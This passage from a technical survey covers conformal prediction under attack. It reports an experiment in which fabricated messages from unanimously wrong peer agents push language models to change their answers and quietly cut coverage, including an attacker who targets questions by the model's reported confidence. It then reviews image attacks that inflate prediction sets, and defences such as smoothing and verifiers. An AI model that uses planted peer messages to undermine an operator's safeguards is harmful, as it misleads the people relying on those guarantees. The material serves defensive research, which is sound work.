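These figures treat each model's answer to each question as a separate case. Hu and Su also averaged the four models' probabilities to form a single system, as an operator might, and its coverage fell from 90.1% to 75.7%. They then sorted the questions by the probability the system gave to the correct answer before any peers appeared:

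| Position in the ranking | Coverage alone | Coverage with wrong peers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth (mostly outside the threshold) | 13.4% | 23.6% |
| Next tenth (just inside it) | 87.3% | 47.4% |
| 20–40% | 100.0% | 70.7% |
| 40–70% | 100.0% | 84.3% |
| Top 30% | 100.0% | 97.3% |

Coverage fell by 40 points in the tenth just inside the threshold, as expected from the crossing argument. That accounts for only about 4 of the 14 points lost overall, because the attack also greatly reduced coverage on questions where the system had been fairly confident. Coverage rose in the lowest tenth, where the system was already confidently wrong. When the peers shifted probability away from its wrong answer, some of it moved to the correct one.

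The ranking in this table requires the answer key, which the operator has but an attacker may not. The attacker in the previous section used reported confidence instead and did about as much damage to a chosen tenth, so the attack hardly depends on having the key. The resulting drop in overall coverage, from 90.1% to 86.0%, would be hard to notice because coverage varied by about 3 points from split to split even without an attack.

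The 40-point loss is a rough estimate. The averaged system answered about 300 questions, so the tenth of them just inside the threshold is only about 30 questions, and coverage in that group varied by some 20 points between splits. The loss is too large to be chance, but it could easily be 30 or 50 points on another set of questions. The general effect is better established than its size in any one group, because a broader run with six models and seven kinds of task found a larger overall loss, with coverage of 69.8% under unanimous wrong peers.

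Averaging the four models gave little protection. They all read the same fabricated messages, so they tended to err together, and the averaged system lost more coverage just inside the threshold than three of the four models did individually. The loss also affects rules that let a system act alone when the prediction set contains only one answer, because an attack can leave a wrong answer as the only one in the set.

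### Which models give way

When they answered alone, Gemma and Qwen-7B gave the correct answer average probabilities of 0.75 and 0.77. When all their peers gave the same wrong answer, Gemma's average fell by 0.15 and Qwen's by 0.75. With a separate threshold for each model, Gemma kept 90% coverage and Qwen fell to 61%. But Gemma's coverage fell by 16 points on the tenth of questions just inside its threshold, and an operator who measured only overall coverage would have missed this drop.

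Using a larger model didn't help either. Qwen2.5-32B was the most confident model before the peers appeared, but its coverage under pressure was 63%. On the questions just inside its threshold, coverage fell from 87% to 30%.

Hu and Su looked for a measurement to identify vulnerable models in advance. Across six models, neither accuracy nor confidence on clean questions reliably predicted coverage under pressure. The share of answers a model changed to match its peers predicted it better, with rank correlations of −0.89 on the two main question sets and −0.71 on the seven tasks. A correlation of −1 would mean that this share ranked the models perfectly from most to least vulnerable. The ranking often held when they measured answer changes on one task and coverage on another, so an operator comparing models may be able to run a first test before collecting data from the intended use. Six models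 are too few to set a safe cut-off for this share.

The experiment used only open models from 2024 and multiple-choice questions, with the models' own probabilities for each option as scores. The peers' conversation was fabricated and always contained six messages, so the results don't show how many wrong peers it takes to cause the loss. The experiment also didn't include an end-to-end attack on a working multi-agent product. The 16-point loss is evidence that coverage measured on a model's solo answers can fail when the model answers after reading peers' messages, but it doesn't predict how large the loss would be in another system.

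### Why the usual repairs fall short

As the previous section explained, reweighting changes nothing here, and giving each model its own threshold leaves most of the coverage loss. But separate thresholds do show that Llama loses coverage too. With one threshold for all four models, its coverage under pressure was 99.3%. The other three models gave the correct answer a probability below 0.001 on 12% to 21% of questions, so the shared threshold had to be low enough to keep any answer with a probability of about 0.0004 or more. Llama seldom gave the correct answer a probability that low. With its own threshold of about 0.013, its coverage under pressure was 72%. A test should therefore use the threshold that the model will have when deployed.

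Lowering α reduces the loss of coverage but makes the prediction sets larger. For the averaged system, coverage just inside the threshold was 43 points short of its target at α = 0.1 and 21 points short at α = 0.05, while average set size under pressure rose from 2.4 to 3.3 of the four options. A looser threshold lets in more answers, but some cases always fall just inside it, and the attacker can push those out. At α = 0.01 the loss disappeared because the sets excluded almost nothing.

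Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored coverage to 90.0%, and on the tenth where coverage had fallen to 47%, it rose to 84%. The minimum probability for keeping an option dropped from 0.103 to 0.009, and the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 options. This worked better than setting α = 0.05, which needed larger sets and still left a gap in coverage.

Hu and Su don't count this as a practical repair, arguing that an operator who could tell which questions an attacker will target could simply drop them. But an operator can put every calibration question under pressure without knowing the attacker's targets. The operator does need a good idea of the messages to expect, since more persuasive ones could lower coverage again. Hu and Su list calibration on simulated peer conversations among the defences that still need testing.

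### A floor under attacks nobody has tried

If an attack brings coverage down to 74%, worst-case coverage is about 74% or lower, and a better attack might reduce coverage further. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to prove a lower limit on coverage for a system the operator leaves unchanged.

The method uses the worst scores from the previous section for evaluation instead of calibration. The operator takes a fresh set of labelled cases and computes each one's worst score, or an upper limit on it. If this number is at or below the frozen threshold, no permitted attack can remove the true label from the prediction set. The share of such cases, minus an allowance for sampling error, is a lower bound on coverage. With a probability the operator chooses, the bound holds for every attack and every budget at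 once, provided the cases are independent draws from one distribution.

Covering every budget at once loosens the guarantee only a little. Suppose 80% of 5,000 evaluation cases pass at some budget, and the operator accepts a one in 10,000 chance that the guarantee fails. The formula then gives a floor of about 77%. If an actual attack reduced coverage to, say, 79% in a test, worst-case coverage would be between about 77% and 79%.

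The evaluation cases have to be different from the calibration cases. The threshold comes from the calibration scores, so coverage on those cases looks better than it will on others. Massena and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in a 2022 guarantee by Gendler and colleagues and in a 2024 paper that built on it.

The tighter the limits on the scores, the more informative the floor. Massena and colleagues get tight limits by using image classifiers designed to restrict how fast the output can change as the input changes. When they instead used a general-purpose verifier on a conventional network, the floor was more pessimistic. Their limits apply to small changes measured by straight-line distance between images, and the attention-based networks behind most language models generally have no overall limit on how fast their output can change. An operator of a system like Hu and Su's can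 measure the effect of particular messages but has no comparable floor.

### Attacks that make the sets useless

A user who wants to stop a system from answering can add wrong answers to its prediction set while leaving the true one in. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) calls a prediction set "coverage reliable" if an adversary cannot remove answers from it, and "size reliable" if an adversary cannot add any. The paper studies tampering with training and calibration data, but the distinction also applies to altered inputs. Recording set size in the test reveals attacks that add answers.

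Freezing the threshold limits this damage under the score used in the running example. A threshold of 0.80 admits only options with a probability of at least 0.20, and at most five options can have a probability that high at once. This limit keeps the sets fairly small when there are 100 possible labels, but it offers no protection on a four-option question, because all four options can qualify.

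Prediction sets can be larger under attack if the operator loosens the threshold to protect coverage. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, attacked both the calibration and the test images. On normal images, their classifiers with standard training produced sets averaging 1.03 labels for CIFAR-10, which has 10 labels, and 2.39 for CIFAR-100, which has 100. Under attack, coverage stayed high but the sets contained nearly every label.

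Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images, made the sets informative again. Under a strong standard attack, they averaged 2.5 labels when there were ten possible labels and 14.3 when there were a hundred. Qian and Xing likewise found that adversarial training made the sets much smaller on four image collections. However, it also gives ordinary users somewhat larger sets. On unaltered images, the sets from Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained models averaged 1.6 labels out of ten and 6.2 out of a hundred.

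Higher accuracy under attack can come with larger prediction sets. On CIFAR-100, a training variant called MART raised accuracy under attack from 24.9% to 27.4%, but the average set grew from 14.3 labels to 15.3. The attack that lowered accuracy most produced sets averaging 14.3 labels, while a weaker attack produced sets averaging 23.8 on the same models. An operator who tests only with the attack that causes the most errors may therefore underestimate how large the sets can become.

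*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed directly to enlarge prediction sets. It changes an image imperceptibly so that as many wrong labels as possible score at least as high as the correct one. The attacker doesn't need to know α or the threshold. Bao, Dang and colleagues also trained a model on images altered by this attack. The table compares it with models trained on a standard attack, PGD, and with two variants of adversarial training.

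| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, size attack | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, size attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4.15 | 4.50 | 32.9 | 39.2 |
| TRADES | 1.51 | 4.02 | 8.8 | 32.3 |
| MART | 1.29 | 5.40 | 8.7 | 35.4 |
| Size attack | 1.24 | 3.11 | 8.4 | 32.1 |

Coverage stayed between 89% and 91% throughout because Bao and colleagues also attacked the calibration images. The figures therefore measure how large the prediction sets must be to keep coverage under a known attack. They don't measure the size attack's effect on a system whose threshold was set on clean images and then left unchanged.

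The new attack produced only slightly larger prediction sets than existing attacks. Against the TRADES model on CIFAR-10, the sets averaged 4.02 labels, compared with 3.97 under a long run of PGD. The new training method made more difference with ten labels, reducing the average set under attack from 4.02 labels to 3.11. With a hundred labels, its sets were only 0.2 labels smaller than those from TRADES, and under a ten-step PGD attack TRADES produced smaller sets, with 32.1 labels compared with 33.9.

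## Widening prediction sets by randomized smoothing

A change to a photograph that nobody can see can make a classifier's score jump. An operator who calibrates on worst-case scores therefore needs an upper limit on them, and randomized smoothing provides one for almost any model. It replaces the score with its average over many noisy copies of the input, and this average changes slowly as the input changes.

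An image is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually scaled from 0 to 1. The distance between two images is the straight-line distance between their lists. A user with perturbation budget ε may replace the image x with any image x′ within distance ε of it.

### Why an average over noise moves slowly

Randomized smoothing works with any score s(x, y) between 0 and 1. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of x and averages the score over all possible noise. The result is the averaged score, s̄(x, y).

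The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and those of x′ form a cloud of the same shape around x′. If ε is small compared with σ, the clouds mostly overlap, so the two averages are taken over nearly the same images.

To see how far apart the averages can be, suppose that s̄(x, y) = p. The average at x′ is highest if the score equals 1 on the images that are relatively more common in the second cloud, and 0 on all others. Those images lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the line from x to x′. Moving the centre of the cloud towards that side by ε, or ε/σ standard deviations, raises the share of the cloud beyond the boundary from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ). Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. No other score between 0 and 1 can raise the average further, so for every model

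Φ⁻¹(s̄(x′, y)) ≤ Φ⁻¹(s̄(x, y)) + ε/σ.

After conversion by Φ⁻¹, in other words, an averaged score can rise by at most ε/σ.

### The widened threshold

The operator calibrates on clean images as usual, but with averaged scores, and gets a threshold t. The calibration scores and the new clean score are still exchangeable, because the same averaging rule applies to every case. When an image arrives, the operator keeps every answer whose averaged score is at or below

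t′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(t) + ε/σ).

Suppose the ordinary set at the clean image x, computed with averaged scores and the threshold t, contains the answer y. Then s̄(x, y) ≤ t, so by the inequality s̄(x′, y) ≤ t′, and the widened set at the altered image x′ also contains y. The widened set at x′ therefore contains every answer in the ordinary set at x. Since the ordinary set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α, the widened set does too, whichever x′ the user picks and however much the user knows about the threshold.

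With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.125, the ratio ε/σ is 0.5. A threshold of 0.90 converts to 1.28, rises by 0.5 to 1.78, and converts back to about 0.963. If the score is one minus the model's probability, the minimum averaged probability for keeping a label falls from 0.10 to 0.037.

Take an image with ten possible labels and averaged probabilities of 0.62, 0.14, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0.006 and 0.004. The ordinary set has two labels and the widened set has five. Other ratios give the following, if the threshold before widening stays at 0.90:

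| ε/σ | Widened threshold | Lowest probability kept | Labels in the example set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.937 | 0.063 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.963 | 0.037 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.011 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 | 10 |

Adding more noise allows a bigger budget for the same amount of widening, because the widening depends only on the ratio of budget to noise. But noise also hides the object in the picture, so the model spreads its probability over more labels and the sets are larger before any widening.

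### Correcting for sampling error

Gendler and colleagues proposed this method in 2022 as randomized smoothed conformal prediction, or RSCP. Nobody can compute a neural network's exact average over all possible noise, so the operator runs the model on N noisy copies of the input and takes the mean. Gendler and colleagues treated this estimate as the exact average. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) pointed out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that the guarantee then no longer holds, because the inequality limits how far the exact averages can move, but two estimates can differ by more than that through sampling error alone.

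One repair is to put an error margin around every estimate, but all the margins have to hold at once because the threshold depends on all the calibration scores. Yan and colleagues give an example with 10,000 calibration cases. If each margin has a 99.9% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is about 0.005%.

Their version, RSCP+, avoids this by using the estimate itself as the score. Conformal prediction allows random scores, provided the operator draws the noise in the same way for every case. The calibration scores then need no margin. Only the new case does, because its clean estimate has to be linked to its altered one through the exact averages. That takes two margins of size

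b = √(ln(1/β)/(2N)),

each of which fails with probability at most β. The operator calibrates at 1 − α + 2β to pay for these failures, and keeps an answer if its estimate is at or below Φ(Φ⁻¹(t + b) + ε/σ) + b.

Yan and colleagues used β = 0.001 and 256 noisy copies, which makes b about 0.116. With a threshold of 0.90, t + b is above 1, so the rule keeps every answer. At ε/σ = 0.5, the rule keeps every answer for any threshold above about 0.64, and with a threshold of 0.90 it would need more than 5,000 copies to exclude any. In their experiments, the corrected method returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

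### Shrinking the corrected sets

Yan and colleagues then changed the score to spread out the values near the threshold, because raising a threshold adds few answers if few scores lie just above it. They replace each score by its rank among the scores of 500 further labelled images, which gives a number between 0 and 1, and pass the rank through a steep S-shaped curve centred at 0.9. A rank of 0.89 becomes 0.02 and a rank of 0.91 becomes 0.98, so a narrow band of ranks around the threshold takes up nearly the whole scale. In ordinary conformal prediction, a change that preserves the order of the scores does not affect the sets. It matters here because the operator averages the scores after the change and then raises the threshold by a fixed amount.

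With this transformation, the average set fell from 10 labels to 2.29 on CIFAR-10 and from 100 to 26.1 on CIFAR-100. Simulating the procedure in each batch while training the network reduced the CIFAR-100 figure to 18.3 but didn't help on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the transformation alone still gave trivial sets under the one-minus-probability score, but adding a tighter error margin that accounts for the samples' variance reduced them to 59 labels. Sampling error still accounted for part of the set size, since using 4,096 noisy copies instead of 256 on CIFAR-10 gave an average of 1.82 labels.

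*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) tightened the bound. The derivation above assumed a score that equals 1 on one side of a boundary and 0 on the other. Real scores are rarely so extreme, and the operator can check this from the distribution of the noisy copies' scores, not just their mean.

Suppose half of an image's noisy copies score 0.85 and half score 0.95, so the mean is 0.90. If only the mean is known, an attacker with ε/σ = 0.5 could raise the average to as much as 0.963. But the distribution shows that every copy scores between 0.85 and 0.95, so the attacker can at most raise the share of high-scoring copies from 50% to Φ(0.5), or 69%, which gives an average of 0.919. The method, called CDF-aware sets (CAS) after the cumulative distribution function, repeats this calculation for a series of cut-offs and adds up the results.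 If every copy scores either 0 or 1, the resulting bound is no tighter than the one based on the mean.

CAS puts an error margin around every calibration case. This widens the margins less than Yan and colleagues' example suggests, because the operator can demand more confidence for each case, and the margin then grows only with the square root of a logarithm of the number of cases. With 10,000 noisy copies and a 0.5% chance that any margin fails, the margin on the distribution is 0.017 for a single case, 0.023 for 150 cases and 0.028 for 10,000. The number of copies matters far more. With 256 copies and 150 cases, the margin would be 0.147. This explains why the 2024 experiments used 10,000 copies of every image, a requirement that Zargarbashi and colleagues list among the method's main limitations.

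### Counting passes instead of averaging scores

In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) reduced the number of noisy copies to about 150 on CIFAR-10. Their method, BinCP, checks whether the answer's score on each copy is at or below a cut-off, and accepts the answer if a large enough share of the copies pass.

In the image experiments, the required share is 60%. The operator sets the cut-off so that the true answer passes on at least 60% of the copies in the usual ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ calibration cases. An attacker can lower a 60% share to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − ε/σ), which is 40% at ε/σ = 0.5. The robust rule therefore accepts any answer that passes on at least 40% of the copies, before allowing for sampling error.

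This makes the required share the same for every image, so the operator computes one bound for the whole system instead of one per calibration case. Each copy also contributes a yes or a no, so the operator can use an exact confidence interval, which is usually narrower than the general-purpose margins for averages. The bound based on the mean is also tight here, because the quantity takes only the values 0 and 1.

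On CIFAR-10 with 2,000 copies, σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, BinCP's sets averaged 3.48 labels and CAS's averaged 7.82. The difference is smaller for small budgets, with averages of 1.95 and 2.18 at ε = 0.12. On ImageNet with a 90% coverage target, 2,000 copies were too few for CAS to exclude any labels, but BinCP still excluded most of them.

In the same experiments, the noise level that gave smaller sets depended on the perturbation budget ε. At ε = 0.06, BinCP's sets averaged 1.48 labels with σ = 0.12 and 2.43 with σ = 0.5. But the sets with σ = 0.12 grew faster as ε increased. Under a related score, they were trivial by ε = 0.37, while those with σ = 0.5 averaged 3.3 labels. An operator should therefore set the budget before choosing σ to suit it.

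The network also needs to be trained on noisy inputs, as the networks in these experiments all were. The guarantee holds for any model, but without this training the sets may be too large to use. When Zargarbashi and Bojchevski trained a network with σ = 0.12 and smoothed it with σ = 0.25, BinCP's average set at ε = 0.06 had 4.91 labels, compared with 1.84 for a network whose training noise matched the smoothing noise. CAS returned all ten labels for the mismatched network.

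### One noisy copy

Even 150 runs per input are too many for a large model that has to answer quickly. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) introduces RCP1, a method that works without averaging. It adds noise once to each calibration image and once to each new image, then runs ordinary conformal prediction at a stricter level.

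The operator finds the stricter level by applying the same formula to coverage instead of to a score. To keep 90% coverage at ε/σ = 0.5, the operator calibrates for Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.90) + 0.5), or 96.3%. This calculation doesn't require estimating an average, so it needs no correction for sampling error.

The proof starts with a fixed threshold, a clean image and its true label. Let c be the probability that the prediction set contains that label when the operator adds fresh noise to the image. If a user alters the image within the budget, the inequality for averages shows that this probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − ε/σ). Calibration controls only the mean of c across images, but that is enough because the lower bound is a convex function of c, so the mean of the bound is at least the bound evaluated at the mean of c. Suppose c is 100% for half the images and 92.6% for the rest, for a mean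 of 96.3%. Under attack, the first half stays at 100% and the second may fall to about 83%, which leaves 91% overall.

The resulting guarantee is weaker than the earlier one. With exact averages, the earlier methods promise that

P(for every x′ within ε, the set at x′ contains the truth) ≥ 1 − α.

At least 90% of images, on average over calibration sets, are then safe from every permitted change. The one-sample method instead promises that

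the mean, over images and calibration sets, of the lowest chance of coverage at any x′ within ε is at least 1 − α,

where the chance is over the noise the operator adds to x′. There may be no image that is safe from every change. In principle, an attacker could make the system miss the truth one time in ten on every image.

For a single submission, both guarantees limit the average risk to 10%. They differ when the user can see the noise or try again. A user who knows what noise the operator will add can look for an alteration that works with that noise, which Zargarbashi and colleagues note can break coverage. A user can also retry. If an attack lowers the chance of coverage on one image from 95% to 87%, submitting the altered image ten times gives about a 75% chance of at least one miss. Methods that sample many copies also leave some risk on each draw, but the operator chooses how much.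 Yan and colleagues' two margins fail at most 0.2% of the time. An operator who uses a single noisy copy should draw the noise after the image arrives, keep it secret and limit repeats.

The stricter level also requires more calibration cases. The minimum is 26 at ε/σ = 0.5, 88 at ε/σ = 1, and about 370 at ε/σ = 1.5. The CIFAR-10 experiments used about 205 calibration images, too few for ε = 0.75 and σ = 0.5 (a ratio of 1.5), so they produced trivial sets at that setting.

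In return, the operator gets faster predictions. Zargarbashi and colleagues cleaned each noisy ImageNet photograph with one large network and classified it with another. Processing 5,000 photographs took under 3 minutes with one copy of each, while BinCP with 128 copies would take nearly 6 hours. The operator can use the saved time to run a better model, which can shrink the sets more than extra copies would.

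### Set sizes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table compares the methods at a 90% coverage target. "Reshaped" means RSCP+ with the transformed score, and the coverage figures are for unaltered images.

| Data | Method | ε | σ | Copies per image | Coverage | Average set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | RSCP+ | 0.125 | 0.25 | 256 | 100% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | RSCP+, reshaped | 0.125 | 0.25 | 256 | not given | 2.29 |
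| CIFAR-10 | CAS | 0.12 | 0.25 | 2,000 | 96.0% | 2.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | BinCP | 0.12 | 0.25 | 2,000 | 95.0% | 1.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | RCP1 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 1 | 96.1% | 2.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | CAS | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 98.7% | 4.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | BinCP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 98.0% | 3.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | RCP1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 99.0% | 5.30 |
| ImageNet | RSCP+ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 256 | 100% | 1,000 |
| ImageNet | RSCP+, reshaped, tighter margin | 0.25 | 0.5 | 256 | not given | 59.1 |
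| ImageNet | RCP1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 96.4% | 34.0 |
| ImageNet | RCP1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 98.9% | 98.5 |

These results come from separate experiments, so small differences mean little. The reshaped version of RSCP+ looks competitive with only 256 copies, but Zargarbashi and Bojchevski point out that it used 5,250 labelled images for tuning and calibration, while they used between 100 and 250. When they reran it with about 380 images, BinCP gave smaller sets.

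One disadvantage for honest users is that coverage above 90% on unaltered images requires larger prediction sets. At ε = 0.5, BinCP's sets contain the true label for 98% of ordinary images, and the extra labels needed for this don't help someone who has altered nothing. For comparison, Zargarbashi and colleagues report an average of 1.41 labels per set for ordinary conformal prediction in one of their CIFAR-10 experiments.

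On ImageNet, the one-sample sets averaged 34 labels out of 1,000, but their sizes varied widely. At ε = 0.25, 8% had a single label and 43% had ten or fewer. A system that acts without human review only when the set has one label would therefore refer most photographs to a person. BinCP needed between 64 and 128 copies to match the size of the one-sample sets, and it produces smaller sets with more copies. Its performance drops abruptly when it has too few. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.25, it returned trivial sets with 60 copies and sets of about 4.2 labels with 70.

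The noise alone provides some of the protection. In attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, coverage of ordinary prediction sets fell to nearly zero under very small changes to the images, but it fell slowly when the operator averaged over noise, even without a widened threshold. The same was true of the one-sample method. An operator who can't use the widened sets may still benefit from smoothing, though without a guarantee.

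### What a pixel budget leaves out

Distance between images poorly describes the changes people make to photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A budget of 0.125, spread evenly, allows each number to change by about 0.002, roughly half a step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Brightening the whole image by 0.01 moves it by 0.55, more than four times the budget. Turning a single black pixel white moves it by 1.73, about fourteen times the budget. Cropping, rotating or shifting a picture usually moves it even further, though a person would give it the same label.

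The guarantee is therefore useful against an attacker who has to keep changes invisible, for instance because a person also looks at the image. It doesn't protect against an attacker who can put a sticker on a road sign. Other types of noise give bounds for other distances. With a particular kind of uniform noise, for example, BinCP covers budgets on the sum of the absolute changes, and the operator can compute the share of passing copies exactly. But these bounds don't protect against the sticker either, because it changes hundreds of pixels completely.

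Text is harder because nobody can add Gaussian noise to a word. An operator could add noise to the lists of numbers that a language model converts words into. But the lists for two different words are some minimum distance apart, so a budget below that distance covers no change that a user could type. A larger budget has to cover every word the user might substitute, including words that change the meaning.

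An operator can instead smooth text by hiding each word with probability q and averaging the score over many such copies. Suppose a user replaces k words. If the same positions are hidden in both the original and the altered message, the copies are identical whenever all k replaced words are hidden, which happens with probability qᵏ. The two averages can therefore differ by at most 1 − qᵏ. Hiding 90% of the words limits the difference to 0.1 for one replaced word, but leaves an average of only two words in a 20-word message. Three replaced words raise the limit to 0.27, which widens a threshold of 0.80 to more than 1, so every prediction set includes every label.

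Zargarbashi and colleagues' 2024 paper covers such data, with a budget that counts added and deleted entries separately. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski tested such budgets on Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers in which each paper's entries record the words it contains. Their noise deleted 60% of the present entries and added 1% of the absent ones. The largest budget allowed one added entry and three deleted ones, far fewer changes than a spammer makes to a message. They caution that the test assumes the operator has already seen the clean network, so it compares methods fairly but is not evidence of protection in use.

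Guarantees based on the number of changed words also fail to cover text planted around the input, such as Hu and Su's six fabricated messages. If those messages totaled 70 words and the operator hid a random 90% of the words in each copy, fewer than one copy in a thousand would have every planted word hidden. The bound would then allow the averaged score to take almost any value.

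## Verifiers, calibration on attacked data, and mixed defences

Randomized smoothing works with almost any model because it doesn't depend on how the model computes its scores. If the network is small and the operator can inspect it, they can bound its scores without adding noise. For a large model, an operator with a good idea of which attacks to expect can calibrate on those attacks alone, but the guarantee is narrower.

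### Bounds from a verifier

A verifier is a program that computes upper and lower limits on a network's outputs over every input within the perturbation budget. Fast verifiers compute the range of possible values one layer at a time. Suppose a pixel can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and a network copies it into two neurons and subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. But if the verifier tracks only the range of each neuron, it computes −0.2 to 0.2, because the ranges don't record that the two neurons are always equal. The limits are valid but loose, and they get looser over the layers. Exact verifiers take far too long on large networks.

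*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses these limits in the two repairs for altered inputs described earlier. VRCP-I corrects the incoming input at test time, and VRCP-C calibrates on worst-case scores. Unlike smoothing, neither method has sampling error to correct for or noise that the operator must keep secret.

The table gives coverage and average set size on images altered by PGD, an attack that takes many small steps towards a worse prediction. The target coverage was 90%.

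| Data | Budget | Ordinary sets | VRCP-I | VRCP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 0.03 | 87.8%, 1.72 | 98.6%, 4.45 | 99.5%, 5.02 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 0.02 | 89.0%, 6.70 | 97.1%, 22.5 | 98.3%, 23.7 |
| TinyImageNet (200 labels) | 0.02 | 88.6%, 38.2 | 95.8%, 72.5 | 96.5%, 77.8 |

The attack lowered the ordinary sets' coverage by only one or two percentage points, while VRCP-I made the sets two to three times larger. Some of that increase protects against attacks stronger than PGD and some comes from loose bounds, but the experiment can't separate the two. The attack budgets are also tiny. A budget of 0.03 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each colour value by about a seventh of a brightness step.

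In the same tests, the smoothing method RSCP+ returned every label, and its reshaped version averaged 8.36 labels on CIFAR-10. This comparison is unfair to smoothing, because Jeary and colleagues hadn't trained their networks on noisy images. With a network trained on such images, the later smoothing method BinCP averaged 1.48 labels at twice the attack budget. A verifier is therefore no longer the obvious way to get small prediction sets when attacks on images are measured by straight-line distance.

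Verifiers are more useful for other distances and other kinds of answer. When Jeary and colleagues limited the change to each colour value to 0.001, VRCP-I's sets averaged 2.26 labels on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.74 for ordinary sets. The researchers also predicted a number, the total reward that simulated agents would collect from a given starting position. For numerical answers, the network estimates the lower and upper ends of an interval, and conformal prediction moves both outwards by the threshold. VRCP-I first replaces the lower end with its lowest possible value and the upper end with its highest. In one task with a budget of 0.04, an attack reduced the coverage of ordinary intervals to 74.5%. VRCP-I had 98.5% coverage with intervals about 75% longer.

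### What size of network a verifier can handle

The networks in these image experiments had four to six layers. Their top prediction was correct for 77% of CIFAR-10 test images, 56% of CIFAR-100 images and 30% of TinyImageNet images, so even their ordinary prediction sets were large. Computing the limits took about 0.5 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 seconds on CIFAR-100. VRCP-C would therefore need about nine hours to process 4,500 CIFAR-100 calibration images, but only once. VRCP-I makes every user wait about 7 seconds but produces slightly smaller sets. For the TinyImageNet network, which was the largest, Jeary and colleagues used a faster verifier with looser limits, which took 0.2 seconds per image.

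According to Massena and colleagues, a verifier's computation grows with the square of the number of neurons and layers. Their own networks avoid this computation by limiting how fast the output can change. If a score can change by at most L per unit of distance and the attack budget is ε, a label that scores s on the received image scored at least s − Lε before tampering. The subtraction takes almost no computation, so the method runs about as fast as ordinary conformal prediction, even on ImageNet. But the operator has to train such a network from the start and can't apply the method to an ordinary model bought from someone else.

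*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes verification as still mostly for small networks of known design. It compares methods on ImageNet by the share of images on which a classifier's single answer is both correct and provably unaffected by any change within 0.14. A verification method that runs the network once reached 35%, and smoothing with 2,000 runs reached 56%. The two used different networks, so the gap doesn't reflect the methods alone, but it fits the general pattern. An operator with a large model, or one reachable only through an interface, should use smoothing if the guarantee must cover every small change.

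### Assuming that attackers use known tools

Carlevaro, Oneto and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient and Robust Conformal Prediction under a Realistic Threat Model*, argue against trying to cover every small change to an input. Finding the most damaging change is computationally intractable in general, so a verifier enlarges the sets to guard against changes that no attacker could find. They instead assume that the attacker knows everything about the model but uses only attacks from a published list, with the settings given there.

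The operator runs every listed attack on every calibration image and keeps the worst score for each image. This is worst-score calibration over a short list of altered images instead of every alteration the budget allows. The guarantee holds whichever listed attack the user picks for each image. All the extra work happens before deployment, and the operator needs access to the model's internals only if the attacks do.

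The intractability argument is weaker than it sounds because an attacker only needs a change that pushes the true answer's score past the threshold, not the worst possible change. The list also covers less than it appears to, since running a listed attack for more steps, or restarting it from random points, makes it a new attack. Carlevaro and colleagues accept that new attacks will appear and propose adding each one to the list and recalibrating. That restores the guarantee for later users, but not for those who relied on the prediction sets before anyone discovered the attack.

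Carlevaro and colleagues report an average of 12.3 labels per set on TinyImageNet for their method, compared with 69.6 for VRCP-I and 35.9 for ordinary conformal sets. But they also show that calibrating on attacked scores can only raise the threshold. With the same network, score and test images, their sets must therefore contain every label in the ordinary sets, which means at least 35.9 labels on average. Something besides the threat model must differ in the comparison.

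Their tests on larger networks better show how much the method can enlarge the prediction sets. They allowed each colour value of an ImageNet photograph to change by up to 4/255, or four brightness steps, and calibrated on the worst of four attacks. The sets averaged 8.4 of the 1,000 possible labels with the most robust network they tested, but contained all 1,000 with a standard network. Calibration can restore coverage for any model, but how informative the sets are depends on how well the model itself withstands the attacks.

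### How strong an attack to calibrate on

The simplest way to calibrate on attacked data is to use one attack at one strength, and the usual guarantee holds if users apply exactly the same attack. When the strengths differ, Qian and Xing's theory predicts that coverage rises with the strength of the calibration attack and falls with the strength of the test attack. The theory applies to small changes and smoothly varying scores.

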